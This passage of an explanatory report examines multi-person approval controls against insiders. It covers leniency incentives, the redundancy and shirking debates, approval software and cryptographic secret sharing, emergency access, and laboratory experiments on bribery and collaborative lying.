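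Reducing the penalty for whoever confesses first can give colluders a reason to confess. Suppose a requester and an approver have colluded, and each faces a $150,000 penalty if the organisation finds out. If neither confesses, there is a 10% chance that it will, so silence costs each of them $15,000 on average. Confessing costs the full $150,000, so neither confesses. Now suppose the organisation reduces the penalty to $20,000 for whoever confesses first. Silence still costs less for someone who completely trusts the other to stay silent. But if only one confesses, the other pays $150,000. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first and pays $85,000 on average. Confessing therefore costs less on average for anyone who thinks there is more than about a 7% chance that the other will confess.

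A larger quorum makes this fear stronger. For someone with three accomplices, a 3% chance of confession from each is enough.

Landeo and Spier (2018) tested the idea in an experiment in which groups could commit harmful acts and those who reported early received reduced penalties. Leniency led participants to report themselves promptly, which Landeo and Spier call a "race to the courthouse". According to *Corruption and Asymmetric Sanctions* (Perrotta Berlin, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2023), governments have seldom used unequal punishment against corruption, although China introduced it for some forms of bribery in 1997.

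*Fighting Corruption with Asymmetric Penalties and Leniency* recommends punishing bribe-takers less for accepting the money and more for doing what it was meant to buy. The requester would then risk the approver keeping the bribe and refusing the request. But *Legalizing Bribe Giving* cautions, citing earlier research, that leniency and whistleblower schemes can be counterproductive if the details are wrong. An approver who was certain of immunity could join a theft, hide the proceeds and then confess first. Requiring the confessor to return the money would help with a stolen payment but not with copied secrets, so an organisation that protects secrets should reserve the most generous treatment for people who come forward before the final approval.

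### Whether extra people can make things worse

Rewards and leniency target deliberate wrongdoing, but inattention may let through far more bad requests. Sagan's 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* gives three reasons why adding guards at nuclear sites could reduce security: common-mode failure, shirking and overcompensation.

Common-mode failure is another name for common-cause failure, but Sagan was concerned with failures that the extra component itself introduces. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his example of aircraft engines. An extra engine may keep the plane flying when the others fail, but it may also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures disable every engine. If each engine had a 10% chance of failing, a deliberately high figure, the plane would lose all power 10% of the time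 with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three.

The comparison with approvers is weaker here because a treacherous guard has a weapon and can attack the other guards, whereas an approver who has only a vote cannot let anything through alone. An extra approver can do harm alone if the role also carries other powers, such as access to the secret itself or the ability to reset colleagues' passwords.

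*Shirking* means that people make less effort because they expect others to make up for it. Sagan points out that engineers rarely consider this because mechanical backups are unaware of each other. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, turned the idea into a model. Each of k checkers chooses a miss rate, mᵢ, to minimise

p × m₁m₂…mₖ × B + c(mᵢ)

Here p is the chance that something is wrong, B is the penalty that every checker suffers if nobody notices, and c is the effort of being careful, which rises as the miss rate falls. Cheng proved that each person's miss rate increases with the number of checkers. Whether the group as a whole still improves depends on c. If relaxing slightly greatly reduces the extra effort needed to reduce misses further, people relax only slightly and the group does better.

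With the cost function c(m) = −a ln m, where a is a positive constant, the two effects cancel exactly. Each checker's best choice gives mᵏ = a/(pB), which doesn't depend on k. If a lone approver misses 30% of bad requests, each of two will miss 55% and each of three 67%, so the group will still miss 30%. With c(m) = a(1/m − 1), a second approver reduces the group's miss rate from 30% to 20%, and a third reduces it to 16%. These rates are still much higher than the 9% and 2.7% that the independence formula gives if each approver's miss rate stays at 30%.

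Checkers in Cheng's model shirk because they all suffer the same penalty, and only when the whole group fails. If an organisation instead held each approver responsible for their own misses, even those a colleague caught, the number of colleagues would no longer affect how much care was worth taking. The organisation would have to record each person's decision separately and keep collecting votes after the first refusal.

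Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft, yet its switches were apparently installed upside down. However, the reviewers may all have lacked the same information. Norman adds a fourth problem to Sagan's three, which is that the most dedicated workers bypass controls that get in the way of their work, for example by propping open locked doors. Two busy engineers who agree to approve each other's requests without checking them would be doing much the same, though with no corrupt intent.

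*Overcompensation* means taking more risks because a backup seems to make them safe. Sagan interprets the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger this way. Managers at the company that made its rocket boosters initially supported postponing the launch because of the cold, but changed their minds when an official reminded them that each joint had a second O-ring, or rubber seal, even though the cold had stiffened both. Other accounts emphasise pressure to launch or NASA's gradual acceptance of risk. An organisation with two approvers might similarly stop auditing completed requests or let staff submit riskier ones.

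### The curve nobody had measured

Bunn, replying in the same journal, agreed that guards affect each other's performance but argued that the effect could go either way. Some guards at US nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. With more colleagues, they might stay and fight. One traitor also matters far more among five defenders than among twenty. An approver may likewise find it easier to refuse a senior requester if others are likely to refuse too.

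Bunn also showed how much Sagan's conclusion about shirking depended on an arbitrary choice. Sagan started with a single guard who is 75% effective and subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added. Bunn first tried multiplying effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard instead, then tried 0.95. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack and guards otherwise fail independently, n guards, each effective with probability e, stop it with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

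| Guards | Subtract 0.15 each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, security peaks at two guards and disappears at six. Multiplying by 0.85 instead gives a peak of about 92% at five guards and a slow decline to 85% at ten. Bunn considered multiplication more plausible, because the managers of many facilities employ large guard forces and evidently don't believe that each guard has become useless.

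Applying these curves to approvers is an analogy. The formula fits a rule that requires unanimous approval, since one refusal stops a request just as one effective guard stops an attack. But the percentages are invented examples from an argument about guards, and nothing in the exchange shows how much less carefully an approver reads a request when a colleague will read it too.

In another reply, *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) argued that Sagan had overstated the pitfalls of redundancy, and distinguished between failures that spread from one component to another and failures that share an external cause. For approvers, the two call for different remedies. Hiding earlier votes prevents one person's approval from influencing the next person's, but doesn't help if everyone has read the same false summary.

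Ghaffarzadegan used the 2008 simulation of a growing guard force to test Sagan's three mechanisms, partly because real data were scarce. Common-mode failure, in the form of infiltration, made adding guards backfire. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation did not backfire by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. In an earlier version of the model, managers respond to a fall in security by hiring more guards. This overstretches supervision and lets in more infiltrators, so the managers keep hiring until the budget runs out. An organisation that adds an approver after every incident could enter a similar cycle if nobody has time to check how well the approvers are working.

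Bunn's most important point was that nobody knew how adding guards actually changed security. No public data showed how strong any of these effects were at different sizes of guard force, and the answer might vary between facilities and cultures. One program that US analysts used to model attacks drew on past military engagements and did not explicitly include shirking, so it found that more guards were better. Bunn proposed collecting data from mock attacks in which both sides carry weapons like those used in laser tag. He wanted independent teams to design the exercises, because guards were unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirked. He also acknowledged that guards know when an exercise is under way, which probably makes them more alert than usual.

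Approvals should be easier to measure, because test requests can arrive without warning. An organisation could send some to one approver and others to two, and compare how many get through. If a lone approver misses 30% of them, two who check independently should let through about four or five out of 50, while two who relax as much as in the first version of Cheng's model would let through about 15.

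## How software and cryptography enforce the requirement

An organisation can enforce a quorum with an approval system or with cryptography. An approval system has the power to carry out the action itself, but is programmed to do so only after enough people approve. Cryptography can instead divide that power among several people, so that nobody can act until enough of them cooperate, not even the computers' administrators. Approval systems are more common because they work for almost any action, but the organisation has to trust whoever administers them.

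### From the request to the log

Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager gives employees extra powers for a limited time. According to the *Privileged Access Manager overview*, an administrator first decides who may request certain powers, how long they may keep them and who must approve. An employee then makes a request, with a written reason if the administrator requires one.

Google Cloud's *Approve or deny grants with Privileged Access Manager* includes an invented record of a request for temporary access. Cruz asks to administer a project's file storage for 45 minutes, giving the reason "Renaming a file to mitigate issue #312". Alex approves the request within five minutes, commenting "Access allowed under existing policy". Cruz needs to rename only one file, but the approval grants the whole role for 45 minutes, so Cruz could also delete every file in the project. In another version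 of the record, Alex refuses because the issue has already been resolved, which Alex could not have learned from Cruz's stated reason.

Other systems tie the approval to one exact action. In Google's office software, an administrator might ask to stop requiring a second login step. According to Google Workspace's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions*, the approver sees the current setting beside the proposed one, and the system makes that change as soon as the approver agrees, so the requester can't do something else instead. This works only for actions that the software's designers anticipated. An engineer repairing a broken system often doesn't know in advance which commands the repair will need, so the organisation has to approve a period of access and keep the role narrow.

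Time limits stop requests from outlasting the reason for them. An unanswered request expires after 24 hours in Google Cloud and after three days in Google Workspace.

The system must also establish that the votes come from different people. Google Cloud does not let employees approve their own requests, but such a check compares accounts, so it cannot stop an intruder who controls two of them. AWS's emailed codes make such an attack harder. AWS also strongly recommends keeping approvers' accounts with an outside identity provider, where the administrator of AWS's own login service cannot reach them. The outside provider's administrator then becomes a possible weak point.

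Google Cloud can require two rounds of approval, with up to five approvals in each. Someone may belong to both groups of approvers but can approve only once, and any refusal ends the request. The second group receives the request only after the first has approved it. This saves time, but the second group then knows that their colleagues saw nothing wrong.

An approver can also be a program. Google Cloud suggests having service accounts (accounts for software) or AI agents approve requests after checking them against a company's support tickets. A program doesn't get tired, but if it checks only that a matching ticket exists, a requester who can write tickets can create the evidence for their own request. Anyone who can edit the program can also control what it approves.

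Finally, the system records what happened. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, customers cannot switch off records of administrative actions. Records of who read or changed the data itself are off by default in most services because they can be very large. The log would therefore show that Cruz received the storage role but might not show which files Cruz opened.

The log helps only if the people whose actions it records cannot alter it. Tenable's *DUAL AUTHORIZATION*, a security company's copy of a NIST control, requires two people to authorise moving or deleting audit records that an organisation specifies. Truyo's *AC.L2-3.1.4* reproduces NIST guidance that staff who administer access should not also administer auditing. Otherwise one administrator could grant access, use it and erase the evidence.

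### Splitting a secret

An organisation can divide a cryptographic key, such as one used to decrypt files or sign payments, so that no administrator has all of it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) introduced the best-known method with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that can be opened only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, every group of five would need a lock that none of its members could open, which would require 462 locks. Each scientist would have to carry 252 keys, one for each group of five among the other ten.

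Shamir replaced the locks with arithmetic. Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line

f(x) = 5 + 3x (modulo 17)

"Modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. The three people receive the points (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14) as their shares.

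Any two points determine the line. It rises by 3 between (1, 8) and (2, 11), so its value at x = 0 is 8 − 3 = 5. The holders of (1, 8) and (3, 14) find a rise of 6 over two steps, which is also 3 per step, so they get the same value. The holders of (2, 11) and (3, 14) subtract two steps of 3 from 11 and also get 5.

One share gives its holder no information about the secret. The holder of (1, 8) knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. The secret could be 5 with a slope of 3, or 16 with a slope of 9, since 25 also leaves a remainder of 8. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so the share doesn't make any secret more likely than it was before. If the scheme used ordinary addition instead of remainders, a holder who knew that the slope was positive could rule out secrets of 8 or more.

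Real systems use a very large prime number instead of 17, so guessing the secret is impractical. For a quorum of k, they replace the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1 with random coefficients. Any k points determine the polynomial, but k − 1 points leave every possible secret equally likely, however much computing power an attacker has.

An organisation can also replace its shares without changing the secret. With a new slope of 9, the shares become (1, 14), (2, 6) and (3, 15). A thief who combines the old (1, 8) with the new (2, 6) gets 10, not 5. But any two old shares still give 5, so the replacement helps only if at most one old share survives. If two former employees might have kept theirs, the organisation needs a new secret.

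The basic scheme doesn't detect a false share. If the second holder submits (2, 12) instead of (2, 11), the first two holders will calculate a secret of 4 instead of 5. The second holder knows the false share was 1 too high and can work out that this made the answer 1 too low, and so learns the real secret while the first holder has the wrong one. Later schemes let holders verify each other's shares.

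Participants need not hold the same number of shares. Shamir describes a company that requires three shares to sign a cheque and gives its president three, each vice-president two and each other executive one. This reflects the company's hierarchy, but it provides no protection against a compromised president, who can sign alone.

Using the secret creates a further weakness. In Shamir's example, the executives put their cards into a machine that rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and then destroys the key. Someone who altered the machine to keep a copy of the key could then forge cheques alone. The machine therefore needs protection from tampering, although Shamir notes that it does not need protection from inspection, because it stores no secrets.

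### Signing without rebuilding the key

*Threshold signatures* avoid this weakness. A digital signature is a number that only someone with the secret key can calculate for a given message, but anyone can check. In a threshold scheme, each holder uses a share of the key to calculate part of the signature, and the parts combine into a complete signature without anyone ever assembling the key.

The earlier numbers show how two holders can sign without either sending the other a share. The first two holders could recover the secret key by calculating 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. Suppose that signing meant multiplying the key by the message, and that the message is 4. The correct signature would be 5 × 4 = 20, or 3 modulo 17. The first holder calculates 2 × 8 × 4 = 64, which is 13 modulo 17, and the second calculates −11 × 4 = −44, which is 7 modulo 17. Adding 13 and 7 gives 20, which is also 3 modulo 17.

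In this toy version, anyone could find the key by dividing the signature by 4. The BLS signature scheme does similar arithmetic with points on an elliptic curve, where the division appears to be impractical without a large quantum computer. Unlike Shamir's scheme, BLS is therefore secure only if this problem is hard to solve.

The holders can also create the key jointly, so that nobody knows it even at the start. Each chooses a random line and sends every other holder one point on it. Suppose the lines are 2 + x, 1 + 6x and 2 + 13x. They add up to 5 + 20x, which is 5 + 3x modulo 17. The first holder adds the three values at x = 1, which are 3, 7 and 15, and gets 25, which is 8 modulo 17. This is the same share as before, but no one has seen the key, 5.

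A signature is valid only for the message it covers, so a requester cannot use the holders' approval of one payment to authorise another. But a machine that has rebuilt the key could sign any message.

### Quorums on hardware key stores

A third approach keeps the key whole but stores it in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that can use keys without their leaving it. The device also enforces the quorum. AWS lets customers of its CloudHSM service require a quorum for creating users, deleting them and changing other users' passwords. An officer who tries to do any of these alone receives an error. Requiring a quorum for password changes guards against the same kind of impersonation as AWS's emailed codes do.

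The devices described in Thales' *Multifactor Quorum Authentication* can instead divide the secret that unlocks a role, such as the administrator's, so that several people must each present a part to log in. Their approval covers use of the role rather than each action, so unless they stay to watch, they rely on the person at the keyboard to do only what they agreed.

| Method | Where the whole key exists | What the organisation still has to trust |
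|---|---|---|
| Approval software | In the system, all the time | The system's administrators |
| Shamir's scheme | In one machine, while in use | The machine that rebuilds the key |
| Threshold signatures | Nowhere, if the holders create it jointly | The devices that hold shares and display messages |
| Hardware key store with a quorum | Inside the store, all the time | The store's maker and its quorum settings |

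Secret sharing and threshold signatures guarantee that fewer than k shares are useless, but they can't ensure that k shares belong to k independent people. One person may hold two shares, or one technician may maintain all the laptops that store them. These schemes also can't ensure that the holders are honest or that they understood what they were signing, because a signature covers the data sent to the device, which may differ from the description on the screen. Thieves have exploited that difference to empty cryptocurrency wallets that needed several signatures.

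### Who can change the rule

An insider who can't get enough votes may try to change how many are needed or who casts them. AWS requires an approval team to agree to changes in its own membership or threshold. Detaching the team from a backup vault also requires its approval. For AWS's hardware key stores, setting the quorum size or switching the quorum off requires a quorum, according to *Service names and types that support quorum authentication*.

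The first team is still a weak point because an AWS administrator chooses its approvers and threshold. The team becomes active once everyone invited has accepted, so an administrator planning a theft could invite three friends, and the rule would then make them hard to remove. Someone other than the administrator should check the initial list of approvers.

Google Workspace leaves more power with one person. According to its instructions, a super administrator, the highest level of administrator, can turn off multi-party approval alone by clearing a checkbox and clicking "Save". New changes to sensitive settings then go ahead without approval. Only super administrators can appoint reviewers, and the list of protected actions does not include creating accounts or assigning roles. A super administrator could therefore apparently open a second account, make it a reviewer and use it to approve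 their own requests. The rule still helps against less powerful administrators and against intruders who don't know about these workarounds.

A team that controls its own membership can also lock itself out. If three members of a five-person team leave and the threshold is three, the remaining two cannot approve replacements. AWS recommends a threshold below the number of approvers to preserve availability, and labels approvers inactive if they have not responded in at least two sessions. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced that administrators can also send test approvals to find out who is still reachable. These tests do not show whether approvers would refuse a bad request.

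Insiders can sometimes bypass the approval requirement without changing it. Google Workspace extended multi-party approval to exports from Vault, a tool for searching and preserving a company's messages and files (*Protect sensitive Google Vault actions with multi-party approvals*, 2025). The requirement applies to exports that administrators start in Vault's own interface, but not to those made through its programming interface. Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager grants a role by adding a temporary entry to the project's access policy and later removing it. Anyone with permission to edit that policy directly could grant the same role without making a request.

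Recovery accounts and backups also need scrutiny. Many organisations keep a powerful account for use when every ordinary administrator is locked out, and anyone who knows its password can usually bypass the approval system. Splitting that password with Shamir's scheme and storing the shares in different places would mean that a quorum is needed to recover it. A backup of a key store may be easier to open than the original. Thales notes that one password is enough for backup and restoration on the password-based version of its devices, while the version with physical tokens requires two different tokens.

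### Emergency access

A strict approval requirement can be dangerous when a delay would cause harm. In an earlier version of NIST's dual-authorisation control, reproduced by Tenable, organisations "do not require" two approvals when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. In the current version, NIST only tells organisations to consider the risk. They may now keep the requirement even for urgent safety work, but they have to decide in advance whether a delay or a lone insider is the greater danger.

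AWS advises against using its approval system for operations that cannot wait. Outages in the approval system can add to the delay. If the AWS region that hosts a customer's login service has problems, approvers may be unable to open the portal, perhaps when they need to approve a recovery. Another invented record from Google Cloud shows someone requesting access for "Emergency service for outage" and waiting almost 20 hours for approval. The times are placeholders, but a 24-hour limit permits a wait that long.

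Break-glass access removes the wait for approval by letting a few people act first. Google Cloud customers can let chosen emergency responders gain privileges without approval, and can require them to give a reason. According to Infisical, its software for managing passwords and keys can let designated users approve their own requests if they write a reason. In both cases, one compromised responder is enough to defeat the quorum. A malicious responder may also be able to cause the emergency, for example by disabling a server and then requesting access to repair it.

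Organisations usually compensate with automatic alerts, short periods of access and a review afterwards. Google Cloud can email named administrators when someone's access begins and ends, and it removes the access when the time runs out. But an administrator of the service can turn these notifications off, so a second person should control that setting. An alert also does little good if nobody is on duty to read it.

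Keeping emergency access short limits some kinds of damage more than others. An insider could copy about 450 gigabytes in an hour over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Emergency roles should therefore allow people to restart services, block accounts and restore backups, but not to export data or delete the last copy of it. If a responder needs more access, the organisation could still ask for one approval from someone on call instead of the usual three.

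Organisations can also reduce how often staff need the emergency route. Google Cloud lets employees schedule access up to seven days ahead, so approvers can consider planned maintenance before it becomes urgent. If staff still use break-glass access every week, the ordinary process is probably too slow, and reviewers will struggle to spot a malicious use among the routine ones.

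## Experiments on bribery and lying by pairs

Models of collusion usually assume that a requester and an approver can trust each other to keep an illegal bargain. Since the late 1990s, economists have tested this by paying volunteers to play simple bribery games, in which one player can send money to another in the hope of a favour that harms other people. Experimenters can see every payment, which real officials would hide, and can compare one decision-maker with two in the same position.

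### One official or two

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested the principle directly in a bribery game, which 192 participants at the University of Munich played for ten rounds with the same partners. In each round, a briber has 12 units of money, worth five euro cents each, and can send any number of them to an official. The experimenter triples the bribe because money is assumed to mean more to an official than to a wealthy firm. An official who accepts the bribe can deliver the favour, which earns the briber 16 units but costs the official 4 and the public 24, or keep the bribe and do nothing, which costs the public only 4.

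If the briber sends 5 units and the official delivers the favour, both finish the round with 23 units, compared with 12 each if there is no bribe. If the official keeps the bribe without delivering, the official finishes with 27 and the briber with 7. A purely selfish official would therefore break the bargain in the last round. A briber who foresaw this would pay nothing in that round, so the official would have no reason to deliver in the round before, and so on back to the first. Lasting corruption therefore requires more trust than purely selfish players would have in each other.

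In some groups, two officials had to agree to a deal. They voted separately, and if they disagreed, they saw each other's votes and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute before a final vote. Any disagreement after that counted as a refusal, so either official could block the deal. In one version each official received the full tripled bribe, and in another they split it.

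| Who decided | Average bribe (out of 12) | Both officials backed the deal in their first vote | Corrupt deals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 3.2 | – | 25% |
| Two officials, each receiving the full bribe | 3.6 | 24% | 47% |
| Two officials splitting the bribe | 4.2 | 22% | 42% |

If two officials had each agreed independently and as often as a lone official, both would have agreed only about 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25), but deals succeeded about seven times as often. Splitting the bribe may have helped a little, but the difference between 47% and 42% is statistically weak, and bribers partly made up for the split by sending more. The evidence for a difference between one official and two is stronger, though it comes from only 28 pairs of officials.

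### Between the first vote and the last

Most of the extra corruption arose after the officials' first votes. When each official received the full bribe, both initially backed 24% of deals, almost the same as the success rate with a lone official. They disagreed about another 32%, and 73% of those still went through, although the objecting official could have blocked each one by not changing their vote. When the officials split the bribe, they initially disagreed about 39% of deals, and 53% of those succeeded.

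Even the officials' first votes were not independent. In the full-bribe version, each official initially backed about 40% of deals. If their votes had been unrelated, both would have backed the same deal about 16% of the time, but they did so 24% of the time. Both were reacting to the same bribe from the same person, and in later rounds they had earlier conversations in common.

Schikora argues that discussion helped pairs see the favour as an investment. A pair earns more in the short term by keeping the bribe and doing nothing, but the briber may then stop paying. The officials' messages support this account. Of 132 statements, 56% argued for delivering the favour to keep the bribes coming, or for withholding it once to get a larger bribe next time. One official urged cooperation because "otherwise we won't get any profit in the next period(s)". Only about 12% of statements mentioned the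 harm to others, and the deals under discussion failed in about 38% of those cases. An argument for continuing the arrangement followed more than three-quarters of the statements about harm, and 82% of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal.

Pairs were also more selective about which bribes to reward, which gave the briber a stronger reason to offer a larger bribe. Schikora's statistical model estimates that two officials who each received the full bribe would deliver the favour 9% of the time for a bribe of 2 units and 72% of the time for a bribe of 8. The estimates for a lone official are 15% and 56%.

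If the first votes had been final, the same choices would have produced about as much corruption as a lone official. Officials might have voted differently had they known this, but the result favours approval systems that hide each vote until everyone has decided and do not let anyone withdraw a refusal. Approvers could still talk outside such a system, and other researchers have since linked talking to joint corruption in *Communication increases collaborative corruption* (2024).

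The officials in Schikora's experiment could not report each other or the briber, so it tests a veto without the threat of exposure that usually supports it. Both officials also got a share of the proceeds from the start, whereas a requester in a company would first have to find out whether the second approver was willing to collude.

### The same test elsewhere

*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared groups with individuals in China and Germany. Groups were more corrupt in both countries, whether offering or receiving bribes, except that German women were less corrupt in groups than alone. The public dataset, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), covers 504 students at the universities of Kassel and Nankai who took part in 2009 and 2010.

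In Germany, all-male groups were the most corrupt and all-female groups the most honest, while in China, mixed groups were more inclined to corruption than single-sex groups. Because the pattern differed between the two countries, an organisation could not safely base a rule for choosing approvers on it.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side instead, as when a company requires two managers to approve a payment. Adding this person made no difference to bribes in a single round but reduced them when the game was repeated. Frank and colleagues had found the opposite for groups of bribers, so the effect of a second person on the paying side is unsettled. Approvers are on the side that receives bribes, where there was more corruption with joint decisions in both the Munich experiment and the one in China and Germany.

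### Lying with a partner

A requester and an approver can also cheat without an outside briber, by vouching for each other's false statements. *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) studies this with dice. One player rolls a die in private and reports the number. The second player sees the report, rolls another die in private and reports a number too. If the reports match, each player earns that many euros, so two sixes earn each player €6. Otherwise, neither earns anything. Honest pairs should match in one round out of six on average. No one can prove that a particular report is false, but a pair that matches in almost all of its 20 rounds is almost certainly lying.

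Pairs reported matches several times as often as honest players would, and 48% more often than people who rolled and reported both dice alone. Weisel and Shalvi also changed the payments so that the two players no longer gained equally, which reduced the most blatant lying. It made little difference whose payment they changed, even though only the second player could complete a match. These results suggest an approver may be more willing to approve a false claim if both people gain from it, as when the requester's and the approver's bonuses depend on launching the same product.

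Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017), in *The collaborative roots of corruption?*, repeated the equal-payment version of Weisel and Shalvi's experiment. According to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, they found a similar pattern but a smaller effect, which they attributed partly to differences between the participants. An atlas of replications lists the outcome as "mixed", while *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty* describes the replication as verifying the original findings. The direction of the effect therefore seems more certain than its size.

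Children show the effect too. In *Collaborative Dishonesty: Children Are More Likely to Cheat When They Benefit Together*, schoolchildren rolled dice behind a barrier and received two stickers for every star they reported. Those who shared the benefit with a partner cheated more than those who collected stickers only for themselves.

### What raises and lowers joint lying

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 34 studies of groups that could lie for profit, covering 10,923 participants and 87,771 decisions. On a scale from 0% (the group reported honestly) to 100% (it took all the extra money available), the average was about 36%. Groups left almost two-thirds of the extra money untaken even though nobody could punish them. Leib and colleagues conclude that people want to help their partners but also want to see themselves, and be seen by others, as honest.

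| Circumstance | Associated difference in joint lying, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The lie harms another participant or a charity | 17.5 lower |
| The experiment takes place in the field, such as in a restaurant, instead of in a laboratory | 27 lower |
| The experimenters mislead participants about the set-up | 28 lower |
| The group is all women instead of all men | 8 lower |
| The group's average age is ten years higher | 5 lower |
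| The group can gain one more dollar, when members decide in turn | 1.3 higher |
| The group has three members instead of two | No clear difference |

These associations come from comparing separate experiments, so some may reflect other differences between the studies. The estimate for misleading set-ups, for example, may arise because suspicious participants doubt that their answers are anonymous. That would suggest people lie less when they think someone may be watching.

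The comparison of group sizes matters most for a quorum, but it is the least informative because almost all the studies used groups of two or three, and only one used groups of six. These studies can't show whether five approvers would resist a shared temptation better than two.

Leib and colleagues also compared groups that discussed the matter and gave one joint answer with groups whose members decided in turn (their example is a report that one person writes and others must approve). The groups that answered jointly took about 50% of the extra money, and those that decided in turn took 33%. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but together with Schikora's first votes it gives some reason to have approvers decide separately.

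The combined studies don't support Weisel and Shalvi's finding on shared payoffs. They showed no statistically significant increase in lying when all group members gained equally, compared with groups whose members gained different amounts. Weisel and Shalvi's comparison is better controlled because it changed only the payments within one experiment, but it had just 20 pairs per version. Separating the approver's pay from the requester's success still seems sensible, though its effect on this kind of lying is uncertain.

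### How one liar affects another

In the dice game, some first players reported a six in every round, which would be almost impossible by luck. About 68% of their partners claimed a match every time, compared with only 26% of the partners of less blatant first players. Money probably explains part of the difference, because a match is worth more when the first player always reports six. But even after Leib and colleagues allowed for the amount at stake, second players became more likely to claim a match as the game went on.

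Pairs in which the first player opened by reporting a six went on to take about 52% of the extra money, compared with 20% for other pairs. Some of those opening sixes were honest, so the gap between pairs that began with a lie and those that did not is probably larger. An organisation may therefore be more likely to prevent collusion if it investigates small irregularities between a requester and an approver early, before each has learned what the other will accept.

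Who the partner is also matters. Leib and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gross and De Dreu sorted people beforehand into those who tended to follow rules and those who tended to break them. Pairs of rule-followers took 16% of the extra money and pairs of rule-breakers took 41%. Screening might therefore help, although the rule-followers still lied.

When players of the dice game can change partners, dishonest ones tend to look for another liar. Honest players often stay with a partner who lies, and share the money without lying themselves. An organisation that lets staff choose their approvers should therefore expect some to pick approvers who will collude, and can't count on an honest approver to ask for a transfer. In an office, an approver who passively goes along with a dishonest colleague may look like one who trusts them. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) count a leader's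 wilful ignorance of subordinates' dishonesty as a form of collaborative corruption, and give Volkswagen's falsified emissions tests as an example.

Bribers also appear to choose their targets. The Cologne research centre C-SEB reports an international experiment in which people's willingness to offer a bribe depended on the other person's country and hardly at all on their own country. A requester's beliefs about an approver may therefore affect whether they offer a bribe, even before the approver has done anything, which is another reason to assign approvers at random.

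### Changing the official every round

The best-known test of rotation uses the game from *An Experimental Bribery Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 1999). A firm can send an official up to nine units of money, and the amount is again tripled. The official then chooses between an honest option, which gives each of them 36 units, and a favour, which gives the firm 56 and the official 30 but takes 3 from each of 16 other participants. If the firm sends a bribe of 6 and the official grants the favour, both finish with 48. If the official takes the bribe but chooses the honest option, the official finishes with 54 and the firm with 28.

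The original pairs stayed together for 30 rounds. In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) ran the game again but matched firms and officials at random in every round, without telling them whom they were playing.

| | Same pair for 30 rounds | New match every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Rounds in which the official granted the favour | 43% | 14% |

Rotation reduced the harmful decisions by two-thirds. Firms offered less, and officials who received a bribe were less likely to return the favour, because they couldn't expect the same firm to reward them later. Abbink reaches the same conclusion in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, the journal version of the study.

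Abbink ran the two conditions four months apart, comparing 54 new participants with 36 who had earlier played in fixed pairs at the same university with almost the same instructions. The experiment also changed the official far more often than any government department could. Abbink was testing job rotation, which the German federal government had adopted for sensitive posts, and points out that real rotation costs money because people have to learn new jobs. But approval software can assign a different approver to every request without moving anyone to a new post. In that respect, the experiment is closer to random assignment of approvers than to job rotation.

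Later experiments mostly support the effect of rotation on officials, but not always its effect on bribers. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries were less likely to return a stranger's favour than a regular partner's. German participants playing firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning the favour. Rotation did not change the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

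None of these experiments combined rotation with two approvers. Schikora's pairs played ten rounds with the same briber, which gave them time to build the relationship that Abbink's random matching prevented. The obvious next experiment would change one or both officials every round. If Schikora's explanation is right, much of the extra corruption should disappear, because the argument about next round's profit would be less persuasive.

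### Detection, leniency and oaths

Abbink and colleagues tested whether the risk of getting caught deters bribery by adding a 0.3% chance, each time an official accepted a bribe, that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing. Over 30 bribes, the cumulative risk is 8.6%. Corruption fell significantly, even though participants tended to underestimate the cumulative risk. A small chance of a severe penalty can therefore deter some people, at least when they are told about it.

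Harm to other participants, by contrast, had no apparent effect in that experiment. Leib and colleagues' analysis found an average reduction of 17.5 points, but the reduction was clear only in tasks where group members reported at the same time. Reminding approvers of the people a bad decision would hurt may help, but the evidence is weaker than that average suggests.

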